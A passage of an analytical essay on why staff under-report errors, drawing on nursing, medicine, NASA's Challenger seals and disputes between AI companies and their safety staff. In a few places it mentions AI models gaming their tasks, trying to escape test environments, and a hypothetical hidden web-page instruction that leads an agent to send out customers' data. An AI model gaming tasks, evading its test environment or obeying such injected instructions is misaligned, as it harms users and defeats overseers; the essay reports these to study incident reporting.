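chance of discovery × penalty for hiding it > chance of punishment × penalty for the error

Most nurses have better reasons to report than fear of being found out, such as concern for the next patient, but comparing that risk with the risk of reporting shows how one case can affect thousands of people. Suppose a nurse believes that one report in 1,000 ends a career, and after the verdict she believes it is one in 50. Her own hospital may not have changed, but reports that ended with a thank-you don't make the news, so nothing corrects her estimate. Her chance of being found out if she stays silent is small to begin with, since hospital reporting systems miss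 most harm, and it is close to zero for a near miss that nobody else saw. If fear is what keeps people quiet, near misses should be the first reports to disappear.

After the RaDonda Vaught verdict, nurses repeatedly told Fortune (2022) that colleagues would be much less likely to report their own errors or even near misses. Some considered leaving the profession. KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict* described a nurse practitioner in Oregon who had made smaller medication errors and wondered whether she could be next.

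The research is limited. Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one teaching hospital between May and July 2022. Nearly all said Vaught had suffered severe consequences even though she followed the reporting rules. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses hadn't reported them. These first-hand accounts are more informative than predictions about colleagues, but eight volunteers, some of whom recruited one another, can't show how common the experience is.

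Dekeseredy and colleagues also cite a larger survey that followed an earlier case. In 2011 Kimberly Hiatt, a nurse in Washington State, died by suicide seven months after a drug miscalculation that led to a child's death. The state nurses' association surveyed its members soon afterwards. Half felt that an error would be held against them, and nearly a third said they were hesitant to report one.

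None of this evidence measures a change in behavior. Surveys taken after a scandal can't show what nurses would have answered before it, and Paradiso writes that nurses already feared individual blame before the Vaught verdict. Showing that the prosecution reduced reporting would require comparing capture rates from before and after March 2022. Few researchers followed up on the conviction, according to Dekeseredy and colleagues.

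### AI staff and their employers, 2024 to June 2026

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, chief executive Sam Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because OpenAI would have had no reason to take equity from anyone who signed and stayed silent.

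In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism, to set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

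OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless but giving few details. The criticism is fair, though people who say confidentiality agreements keep them from speaking can hardly be expected to give confidential details.

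Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former colleague of the signatories, gave a more specific account, which Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about weak protection against espionage and, after a major security incident, shared it with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak and denied that the concerns he had raised were the reason.

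Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership post, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), his complaint alleges that he repeatedly warned that the company's neglect of safety in its chatbot Grok would lead it to break the law. Kim says that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions on safety testing and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on safety.

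The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the early coverage gives only one side. The timing Kim describes is suggestive, but a complaint is a set of allegations chosen to win a case, and an employer can have other reasons for dismissing someone the week before a presentation.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

News broke on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside reviewers. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

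OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specifics. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

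Later reports gave more detail about what OpenAI suspected. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says the company reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says the company suspected a leak of model designs. It adds that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which would make any company more worried about leaks.

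The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch (2026) quotes this remark in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by critics of the dismissals.

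Wang says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting, and IT had failed to remove it when she asked. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy, and they destroy evidence that could have cleared the sender. Both sides have an obvious interest in the dispute, since the three researchers would benefit from being seen as martyrs for safety and OpenAI would benefit from denying it. OpenAI hasn't published any proof. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on October 29 to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

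The effect on colleagues may not depend on the answer. According to the letter, the dismissals have made people at OpenAI "afraid to speak" and left everyone guessing what is allowed. This is weak evidence about the mood inside, because the writers had already left and were defending themselves. But it is a reasonable prediction. The company dismissed three people abruptly and gave the public no details, so any colleague who talks to outside safety groups could fear being next.

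### What OpenAI's policy promises

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, public since January 2026, bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It also offers an anonymous hotline and lets employees go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first.

METR and Redwood Research are not government bodies, so the policy's protection for reports to outside authorities doesn't cover conversations with them. The policy's examples of misconduct include unauthorized disclosure to third parties and using unauthorized communication channels. A summary OpenAI published with the policy distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which is still forbidden except in legally protected disclosures. If OpenAI's account is true, the dismissals are consistent with its rules.

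If the researchers' account is true, talking to METR was part of Korbak's job and therefore authorized. The policy doesn't explain how an employee gets authorization to work with an outside safety group or what that employee may share. The letter asks OpenAI to explain both, and OpenAI should do so regardless of who is right about October.

The policy is even less help to an engineer who has caused a failure. The ban on retaliation would apply if the engineer raised the failure as a safety concern. But the policy's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could still lower the engineer's performance rating for the mistake itself. No clause promises leniency to people who report their own errors. The closest provision is in the list of misconduct, which includes breaking an internal AI safety policy only if the breach was intentional. That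 limit is consistent with Marx's view, but the entries on security and confidential information don't have it.

### Accusing an employer and admitting an error

This gap points to the main objection to using the AI disputes as evidence. Kim and the signatories of the 2024 letter were accusing their employers of carelessness or worse, not admitting their own mistakes. Whistleblower laws exist to stop companies from punishing accusers to protect themselves from criticism, but a company that disciplines somebody for an admitted mistake may be doing what its customers would want. People can also be willing to criticize their employer but afraid to admit a mistake. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, but signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much easier than telling a manager that you approved the test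 that got out.

Sorted this way, the direct evidence on admitting errors comes almost entirely from nursing:

| Evidence | What people reported, or might have | What it shows about fear |
|---|---|---|
| Edmondson's eight units | Drug errors, their own and colleagues' | Staff in punitive units probably reported less |
| Vaught case and later interviews | Their own errors | Nurses expected more silence; nobody measured it |
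| OpenAI exit agreements and 2024 letter | Their employer's conduct | Staff said that contracts kept them quiet |
| Kim's lawsuit against xAI | His employer's conduct | An alleged dismissal for speaking up, untested in court |
| Korbak and Balesni | Information shared with outside safety groups | Disputed |
| Wang | By her account, her own slip | Disputed, and not a deployment failure |

Wang's case is the only AI case here that resembles Vaught's. If her account is accurate, she reported a minor slip immediately and lost her job over the same episode. But the slip involved an email, not an AI system that harmed someone, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this was why she lost her job.

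The distinction is less clear in a real failure. Suppose one of the staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue on June 27 had later wanted to report that the decision was wrong. That would have meant admitting their own misjudgment and perhaps criticizing whoever wanted the test to continue. An employee in that position could fear both kinds of punishment, and might learn what to expect from how either a whistleblower or a nurse was treated.

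Even the evidence about people's own errors doesn't separate fear of punishment from fear of embarrassment. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey of 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, about 62 percent agreed that they could lose their professional registration for reporting an error, and 51 percent feared punitive action. But 52 percent said they would rather not report an error than look incompetent in front of coworkers. In the punitive units Edmondson studied, one complaint was that the nurse manager "treats you like a two-year-old", which a nurse could dread even if her job and license were safe.

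## The view that shame keeps people quiet

Even if a company promised never to punish an honest error, and its staff believed the promise, many of them might still keep quiet. People who do skilled, risky work usually think of themselves as competent and careful, and admitting a bad mistake puts that in doubt, often in front of the colleagues whose opinion matters most to them. A promise of immunity can't prevent this, because the admission itself is painful.

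*Shame Competent Response to Medical Error* (Bynum, Thornton and Dolezal, 2025) discusses a doctor called DW, two years out of training, who perforated a patient's uterus while placing a contraceptive device. The patient needed emergency surgery. A few days later, DW had not talked to anyone about it. He felt like a failure, worried that colleagues thought him incompetent, and had sent another patient who needed the device to someone else. Nobody in the story threatens to punish him. His department already knew about the injury and had put it on the agenda of a meeting about complications, but it didn't have his account of what went wrong, which colleagues often need to prevent a repeat. The journal uses such cases to show typical situations, so this one is an illustration and only weak evidence.

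### Guilt and shame

The psychologist June Tangney distinguishes guilt, the feeling that "I did a bad thing", from shame, the feeling that "I am bad". People find it much harder to change who they are than what they do. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* summarizes Tangney's view that guilt therefore leads people to apologize and make amends, while shame leads them to avoid others or lash out. On this view, a nurse who thinks "I gave the wrong dose" would tell somebody, while one who thinks "I'm a terrible nurse" would hope that nobody looks at the chart.

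Tangney and two colleagues tested part of this on 476 jail inmates in *Two Faces of Shame*. Shortly after the inmates arrived, the researchers measured how prone they were to guilt, to shame and to blaming other people. They interviewed 332 of them a year after release and checked arrest records for 446. Guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame others, and those who blamed others reoffended more, but after accounting for blame, shame was associated with less reoffending.

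The second effect came mostly from questions about wanting to hide. An urge to hide may keep a former inmate out of trouble, but in a hospital or an AI company, hiding is the problem. The questionnaire also counted wanting to hide as a sign of shame, so those answers can't be independent evidence that shame makes people hide.

The larger challenge to Tangney's view came from *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?* (2015), in which Colin Leach and Atilla Cidam pooled 90 samples with 12,364 people. They tested whether shame was linked to constructive responses, such as helping others or trying to improve. People who felt more shame responded more constructively when they could repair the failure (an effect size of 0.47, which is moderate) and less constructively when it was harder to repair (−0.34). In a smaller set of 42 samples, guilt and shame had almost the same effect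 after reparable failures. After less reparable ones, only guilt was still linked to constructive behavior.

Liu, Kalokerinos and Slepian (2023), summarizing earlier experiments, write that shame motivates people to restore their damaged self only when doing so is neither risky nor difficult. So shame should silence people most after the worst failures, such as those that cause a death. Even after a milder failure, owning up at work may be too risky for shame to motivate it.

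Psychological research mostly overlooks the difference between repairing a failure and reporting it. An engineer who feels guilty about a bad update can fix it and resolve to test more carefully without ever mentioning it. Most definitions would count this as constructive behavior, even though the company learns nothing from the failure.

### What doctors describe after an error

The clinical version of the shame account takes its name from *Medical error* (2000), in which Albert Wu called the doctor who makes a mistake the "second victim", after the patient. When Wu was a trainee, another trainee missed signs of dangerous pressure on a patient's heart, and the patient needed emergency surgery that night. Colleagues discussed the case repeatedly and judged the trainee incompetent. Wu secretly wondered whether he could have made the same mistake.

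Wu wrote that a doctor who realizes a bad mistake is "seized by the instinct to see if anyone has noticed." That reaction comes before any calculation about lawsuits, and Wu's phrase is probably the best short description of how shame could stop a report. But the doctor he describes also dreads punishment and the patient's anger, and Wu blamed hospital lawyers and risk managers for sometimes discouraging confession. His essay is a personal view, and he did not try to separate these motives.

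Amy Waterman, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and colleagues found that this distress was common. For *The emotional impact of medical errors on practicing physicians* (2007), they surveyed 4,990 American and Canadian doctors and got answers from 3,171 (64 percent). Nearly all had been involved in an error or near miss. *Medical errors significant source of stress for doctors* (2007) printed the effects by how serious the event was:

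| Effect on the doctor | Serious error | Minor error | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More anxiety about future errors | 66% | 56% | 51% |
| Less confidence in their work | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| More sleeplessness | 48% | 33% | 34% |
| Harm to professional reputation | 15% | 9% | 10% |

Doctors were about three times as likely to report losing confidence as to report damage to their reputation. Nearly a third lost confidence after a near miss, when the patient was unharmed. Most of the harm to doctors was evidently to how they saw themselves, as the shame account predicts. But losing confidence is not the same as feeling ashamed, and the published results don't show whether the distressed doctors reported fewer errors. Doctors unhappy with how disclosure to patients had gone had nearly four times the odds of distress after a serious error, but it is unclear whether bad disclosure caused the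 distress or resulted from it.

Scott, Hirschinger and colleagues (2009), in *The natural history of recovery for the healthcare provider "second victim"*, interviewed 31 staff at the University of Missouri's health system, including 10 doctors and 11 nurses, between three weeks and 44 months after an event. They sorted the accounts into six stages:

1. Chaos, while staff work out what happened and treat the patient.
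2. Intrusive reflections, when the person replays the event and feels inadequate.
3. Restoring personal integrity, when they wonder what colleagues think and whether anyone will trust them again.
4. Enduring the inquisition, when they worry about their job, their license and lawsuits.
5. Obtaining emotional first aid, if they can find someone safe to talk to.
6. Moving on, by leaving the job, coping or making something good of it.

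In this order, shame seems to come before fear of punishment, since self-doubt appears at stage two and worry about losing a license at stage four. But the stages overlap, and Scott and colleagues list "How much trouble am I in?" under both the third and the fourth. Twenty of the 31 described a loss of confidence, and 12 feared damage to their reputation. One wondered whether coworkers saw "this loser who doesn't know what is going on".

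The study's bigger limitation as evidence about silence is that Scott and colleagues found nearly all their participants through the hospital's own investigations of safety events. The hospital already knew about those events, so anyone who had hidden an error had almost no chance of being interviewed.

### Doctors who would report and doctors who have

For *Reporting Medical Errors to Improve Patient Safety* (2008), Kaldjian, Jones, Wu and three colleagues surveyed doctors at American teaching hospitals about reporting errors. (This is Barry Wu, not the Wu who wrote the second-victim essay.) They asked what the doctors would do about a hypothetical error and what they had done about real ones, and got 338 responses, a rate of 74 percent.

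| | Minor harm | Major harm |
|---|---|---|
| Would probably report a hypothetical error | 73% | 92% |
| Had reported a real one | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| Admitted not reporting a real one | 16.9% | 3.8% |

Most of these doctors had probably never made an error that killed or disabled someone, or didn't know that they had, so the gap between 92 percent and 3.8 percent doesn't mean that nearly everybody who promises to report fails to. The last two rows are a better comparison. About as many doctors admitted withholding an error as had reported one. If no doctor did both, roughly half of those who acknowledged doing either had reported an error. The true share is probably lower, since some people who hide an error from their hospital will also leave it off a questionnaire.

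Shame could explain the gap between doctors' willingness to report hypothetical errors and their reporting of real ones. Doctors can easily imagine admitting an error, and saying so on a survey flatters them, while a real error threatens their self-image. But fear of being sued could also explain the gap, because a hypothetical error carries no legal risk. Inconvenience and confusion must explain some of it too, because reporting a hypothetical error takes no time, and only 54.8 percent of the doctors knew how to report an error and only 39.5 percent knew which kinds to report.

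Doctors who believed in forgiveness were more willing to report the hypothetical errors. This seems to support the view that shame keeps people quiet, but these doctors may instead have expected their bosses to be lenient.

Other surveys are harder to reconcile with shame as the main cause. According to *Doctors under reporting medical errors to hospitals study suggests*, 41 percent of doctors in an earlier survey, also led from the University of Iowa, had told a patient about a minor error, more than twice the share who had reported one to the hospital. Telling the patient ought to be more shameful than telling the hospital. *Do faculty and resident physicians discuss their medical errors?* (2008) found that most doctors said they usually discussed their errors with colleagues, whose judgment they would fear if shame kept them quiet. Hoffman, in *Physician Attitudes Toward Reporting Errors*,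 describes a survey of 1,082 doctors who were more likely to tell colleagues about errors than to report them to a program, because they were dissatisfied with the reporting systems.

Shame could still explain the pattern, since people can choose a kind colleague to tell, while an incident form goes to strangers. Guilt may explain it better, though. Apologizing to the patient repairs something and talking to a friend brings relief, but a doctor who has never heard back from the reporting system sees neither benefit in filing an incident form.

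Few studies compare shame and fear directly. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals*, a study of 291 staff at an Ethiopian hospital, comes closest. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of reporting were about a third as high among staff who feared legal penalties as among those who didn't, while fear of losing prestige was no longer associated with reporting. This is only weak evidence that fear of punishment matters more than shame, because the study covered one hospital and the same people probably have both worries. Fear of losing prestige also covers only the public side of shame.

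Shame is hard to separate from fear of punishment. In *Disclosure of medical errors*, among doctors at a cancer center who had training in disclosure, 62 percent worried about their reputation, 59 percent about professional discipline and 58 percent about lawsuits. Nurses in Malaysia did distinguish shame from fear of punishment in interviews for *Exploration of Nurses' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceived Barriers towards Medication Error Reporting*. Some dreaded facing family and friends, and some dreaded the investigation and a mark on their record.

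The fear account predicts that reports of near misses will go missing first, while the shame account predicts that reports of irreparable cases will. The hospital record reviews can't show which is right, because they left out near misses and included too few deaths and permanent disabilities for a useful comparison.

### The dispute over the term "second victim"

Wu's phrase spread through hospitals, and some bereaved families came to hate it. Clarkson, Haskell and colleagues (2019), who had each lost a parent or child after failures in medical care, objected to it in *Abandon the term "second victim"*. They wrote that they knew who the real victims were because "we arranged their funerals and buried them." They supported help for distressed staff, but argued that a victim bears no responsibility for what happened, so the label makes preventable harm sound like bad luck. They also complained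 that research on the needs of staff had grown while harmed patients and their families got little research or support.

In *Supporting doctors who make mistakes* (2019), Lawton, Johnson and colleagues replied that they had seldom, if ever, met a health professional who did not punish themselves for an error that harmed a patient. They thought the consequences for these professionals, which include obsessive checking and needless tests, justified keeping the word until people agreed on a better one. They conceded that hospitals often fail harmed patients and their families.

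The reply is persuasive about how staff feel, but the families never disputed that. Their complaint about responsibility fits Tangney's distinction rather well. Telling a nurse that she is a victim may relieve her shame, but it could also relieve her guilt, which is more reliably linked to making amends. Neither side offered evidence that the word changes how often anyone reports. In *The impact of adverse events on clinicians*, Wu, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) had already suggested a compromise of keeping the phrase for use with managers, who remember it, and giving programs for staff a different name.

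### Software and AI staff

Very little research deals directly with shame among software engineers, or among people who build and run AI systems, after a failure, and the closest studies are about other topics.

In *So Am I Dr. Frankenstein?*, Ali (2024) surveyed 600 software engineers in Britain and the United States and found that projects where engineers felt free to discuss problems had success rates 87 percent higher. Success may explain some of this correlation, because engineers on a successful project have fewer awkward things to discuss. Ali argues that software disasters grow when people cover up technical problems, and attributes the cover-ups to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, rather than to shame.

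*Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) found that engineers feel accountable because of their peers' expectations and their own motives, as well as formal rules. People who care about their peers' expectations could feel ashamed when they fail to meet them. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), some programmers felt guilty about relying too heavily on AI coding assistants, and some assumed that any failure was their own fault even when the assistant's limits could explain it. However, they were completing programming tasks and had not harmed anybody.

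Shame may be weaker in AI work than in nursing, because an engineer rarely meets the person a model has hurt and usually shares responsibility for the model's behavior with many others. Shame didn't stop news of the dragging from spreading inside Cruise, though most of the employees who knew had no mistake of their own to admit.

Engineers also have an unusually good excuse. Tangney's shame-prone inmates got into trouble partly by blaming others, and an engineer whose model misbehaves can blame the model. It may even be true that nobody told the model to do what it did. An engineer who had switched off a safeguard could write that in a report, never mention the safeguard, and still have every sentence be accurate.

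## The view that people do not see an incident, or see no use in reporting it

Many people who don't report a failure aren't trying to hide it. To report one, an employee has to notice it, judge that it counts as an incident, and expect a report to do some good. Any of these steps can fail before fear or shame matters. As a hypothetical example, suppose staff notice 70 percent of failures, regard half of those as reportable, and report 40 percent of that half. They would report 14 percent of all failures, the same share that federal investigators found in American hospitals in 2008, even if nobody was afraid. A very low reporting rate therefore doesn't require much concealment.

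### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The best-known account of how people stop seeing a danger is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between sections of the booster rockets, had failed. NASA had known for years that O-rings came back damaged. After reading the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in a 1996 book that NASA's managers had followed their own rules and believed the shuttle was safe. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that it had first looked to her like a typical case of misconduct. She used the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which a group comes to accept as normal something that it first took for a warning.

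Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes how this worked. Engineers expected no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, they treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it, and decided that a second ring would hold if the first failed. They accepted the damage, and the shuttle flew again and came back. The team then compared new damage with what it had already accepted, so slightly worse damage needed only slightly more justification. If a team accepts damage up to 20 percent worse each time, after ten such steps it can be accepting damage about six times as bad as the first.

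Vaughan found that the warnings were easy to misread. Some were mixed, because several clean flights followed after engineers fixed a problem. Others were weak, as in January 1985, when the worst damage up to that point followed three freezing nights in Florida, but engineers thought such a cold spell was unlikely to happen again. By the middle of that year, erosion was occurring on every flight and had become routine. Engineers had predicted it, so each new case seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

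This could happen without anyone keeping a secret. The engineers who opposed the launch the night before had repeatedly recommended flying with the damage. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion. Senior officials didn't know how serious it was, because they depended on the project team's own analysis. NASA also required numbers in its launch reviews, so an engineer with a bad feeling and little data couldn't give colleagues a reason to stop that they would accept.

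NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting damage from loose foam, and investigators found few differences between the organizational causes of the two accidents. Vaughan worked on the investigation, so its findings are weaker support for her theory than independent findings would be. Her account doesn't clear NASA's leaders, because schedule pressure influenced which problems even honest engineers thought were worth a delay.

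Challenger is mainly evidence about a decision to fly, but a smaller case from a Los Angeles hospital deals directly with reporting. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, asked nurses on one unit to choose a drug-safety problem to work on. The nurses chose errors at the medicine-dispensing machine, where people kept interrupting them. All the nurses recognized the danger but rarely reported the interruptions, which were so frequent that they seemed part of the job.

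### Misbehavior that engineers see every day

AI engineers see far more anomalies than NASA did. NASA had flown only 24 successful shuttle missions before the Challenger disaster, whereas a model that runs a million times a day and misbehaves once in 10,000 runs produces a hundred anomalies a day. Reporting each one would leave an engineer no time for other work, so it is reasonable not to try. But an engineer who has dismissed a hundred harmless anomalies may also dismiss a harmful one.

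There are many incidents to report. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes more than 3,000 cases of models gaming their tasks in real use, with effects ranging from minor inconveniences to losses of thousands of dollars. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that agents kept acting in ways their developers did not expect. Johann Rehberger's essay applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies and argues that they treat unpredictable model outputs as dependable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thinks OpenAI has accepted that its models will try to get out of their test environments.

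If so, the June 27 alert may have looked routine to OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the hacking test continue after it, according to Axios. This is a guess, and it is harder to check than Vaughan's claims about NASA. NASA's engineers wrote a formal justification each time they accepted more damage, but an AI engineer can accept an anomaly without writing anything down.

### Why AI failures are hard to classify

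Even an alert engineer may be unable to tell whether an incident has occurred. The same request can produce different outputs on different runs, so repeating it is a weak test. If a fault appears in one run in 20, an engineer who repeats the request ten times has a 60 percent chance of never seeing it again, and may reasonably dismiss the first case as a fluke.

The cause of an incident can be unclear even to the developer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial. An engineer who made one of those changes had no obvious mistake to report.

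The harm may have no clear victim or date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses an allegation that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. No single viewer was clearly a victim, though the effect on the public could be serious. Repeated errors can also be hard to classify. If a small error rate in a chatbot with millions of users affects thousands of them, somebody has to decide whether that is one incident or thousands. The database's editors have proposed recording the repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

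Responsibility is also often split. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that trick a company's AI agent into sending out customers' data. The agent's developer could have filtered its inputs better, and the company using it could have blocked the site. Each can honestly regard the leak as the other's incident, and legal definitions of an incident differ and may not settle whose it is. Each also holds only part of the evidence, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that both keep records for investigators, including logs of the agent's activity.

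### What hospital staff gave as their reasons

Recognizing an incident isn't enough if staff think a report will disappear. The main evidence for this comes from Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, an anonymous survey of 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. About 73 percent of those invited took part. They rated 19 possible reasons for not reporting, including these:

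| Reason for not reporting | Doctors who agreed | Nurses who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I never get feedback on what action is taken | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| The form takes too long | 54.2% | 44.1% |
| The incident was too trivial | 51.2% | 41.2% |
| I see no point in reporting a near miss | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| Reporting is unlikely to change the system | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| I am worried about litigation | 20.7% | 20.6% |
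| I am worried about disciplinary action | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| I don't want the case discussed in meetings | 7.2% | 15.5% |

Fear and embarrassment rank well below the practical complaints. Only 43 percent of the doctors knew how to get the form. A later survey, *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, also found that a lack of feedback and long, complicated forms discouraged staff, though only about 30 percent mentioned each.

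The Australian result is weaker than the table suggests. The reporting system already gave reporters legal immunity, so fear may have scored low because staff were protected rather than because they never needed protection. Being busy is also easier to admit than being afraid, and Evans and colleagues acknowledged that people may have given the more acceptable answer. About twice as many staff complained about missing feedback as doubted that reports lead to change, so many of those who complained may only have wanted a reply.

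AI staff may have their own reasons to think reports are useless. The AI Incident Database's sources on the Hugging Face break-in include a New York Times article whose headline says OpenAI ignored employees who warned about its security. If that is accurate, colleagues who saw those warnings ignored had less reason to raise concerns themselves.

### Whether more reports would help

Carl Macrae, a British psychologist who has studied airline safety, thinks hospitals have made reporting pointless by asking staff to report too much. *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argues that hospitals copied aviation's collection of reports but not its investigations, and concludes that "we collect too much and do too little." Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national reporting system for England and Wales, and another report of an ordinary fall teaches little.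 Staff who keep reporting the same event are reporting well, but their hospital is failing to learn from what they report.

The capture rate counts the hundredth report of a bug as much as the first, though one report may be enough to start an investigation. If each witness independently reports 14 percent of the time, a bug that occurs 20 times has a 95 percent chance of being reported at least once. But this calculation fails if witnesses stay silent for the same reason. When a whole team has come to see an anomaly as normal, 20 occurrences may produce no reports. Normalization is therefore more dangerous than a tedious form, because somebody will eventually fill in the form.

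Macrae argues his case without testing whether hospitals with fewer reports learn more. In *Can incident reporting improve safety*, 62 staff at two London hospitals, all with experience of reporting, thought reporting made care safer. Researchers who had analyzed over 50,000 reports from primary care replied to Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. They agreed that hospitals shouldn't simply aim for more reports, but saw a case for more targeted ones. An AI company with an almost empty incident tracker has too few reports, which is the opposite of the problem Macrae describes.

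### A doctor corrects an AI-written note

Suppose a hospital uses AI software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. One draft gives a patient's dose as 50 milligrams when the patient said 15. The doctor corrects the number and signs the note, and thinks of this near miss as just editing.

If the doctor decides to report the error, they find that the form has boxes for falls, medication and equipment but none for AI. The doctor picks "medication", and anyone who later searches the system for AI errors won't find the report. The hospital may not inform the vendor, and the vendor can't distinguish a corrected error from a change of wording unless it sees the edits and somebody checks them.

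There are few published figures on how often clinicians report such corrections, but research on other technology suggests they would rarely do so. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* cites a finding that staff usually don't report a safety problem they can fix. An AI-written note is unusually easy to fix, so the same may apply to it.

Reporting every correction by hand would also be impractical. If 200 doctors each sign 20 notes a day and 1 percent of the drafts contain an error that matters, the hospital has 40 near misses a day. Nurses in the Los Angeles pilot estimated that each report takes about ten minutes, so reporting them all would take nearly seven hours a day. Software could instead save each draft, compare it with the signed note and flag changes to drugs, doses or allergies for someone to review. It would still miss every error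 the doctor missed. It could also show managers which doctors sign without reading, which might make doctors fear it.

### Remedies and trials

If people stay silent because they don't recognize an incident, a company can write down specific triggers in advance, such as "an agent used a system it had no permission to use", that apply whether or not anyone was harmed. Macrae recommends a specific list with a catch-all category for surprises. Someone outside the team also needs to be responsible for the triggers, since NASA's engineers followed written procedures the whole time their standard was slipping. If people stay silent because reporting seems useless, the remedies are shorter forms, automatic capture and a reply to everyone who reports.

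A controlled trial in 20 hospital units tested several of these remedies, using the survey by Evans and colleagues as its baseline. Ten units got training, a one-page form instead of a three-page one, a telephone line and regular feedback. Compared with the other ten, their reports rose by about 60 per 10,000 patient days on the wards and 40 per 10,000 visits in emergency departments. Reporting didn't improve in intensive care, and doctors still filed only 5 percent of reports. Falls became a smaller share of the total, a change Macrae would presumably welcome. But the new system also let staff bypass their own managers, so reports may have risen partly because staff were less afraid.

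Teaching alone may help. In *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, reports by junior doctors at one hospital rose from 19 to 44 in the eight months after a safety course began. Their intention to report was already high and didn't change, so the course may have taught willing people what to report. However, some of the increase came from junior doctors who hadn't taken the course.

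Seferian and colleagues piloted a program that focused on a chosen problem and used training, reminders and feedback, with mixed results. In the first pilot, on two units, reports rose from four to ten a week, and the share that were near misses rose from 6 to 47 percent. In the second, reports fell from 48 in six months to 41, and those about the dispensing machine fell from 18 to 8, perhaps because nurses were telling the researchers in person instead. Neither pilot had a control group. A randomized trial in 20 nursing units was under way when they published, and they knew of no earlier randomized trial of a program to improve hospital reporting.

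These results are all counts of reports, so none of them shows that a larger share of incidents was reported. There is also little evidence about what happens after a report. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a review of medical devices and other health technology, found no relevant studies of what helps staff resolve the problems behind incidents.

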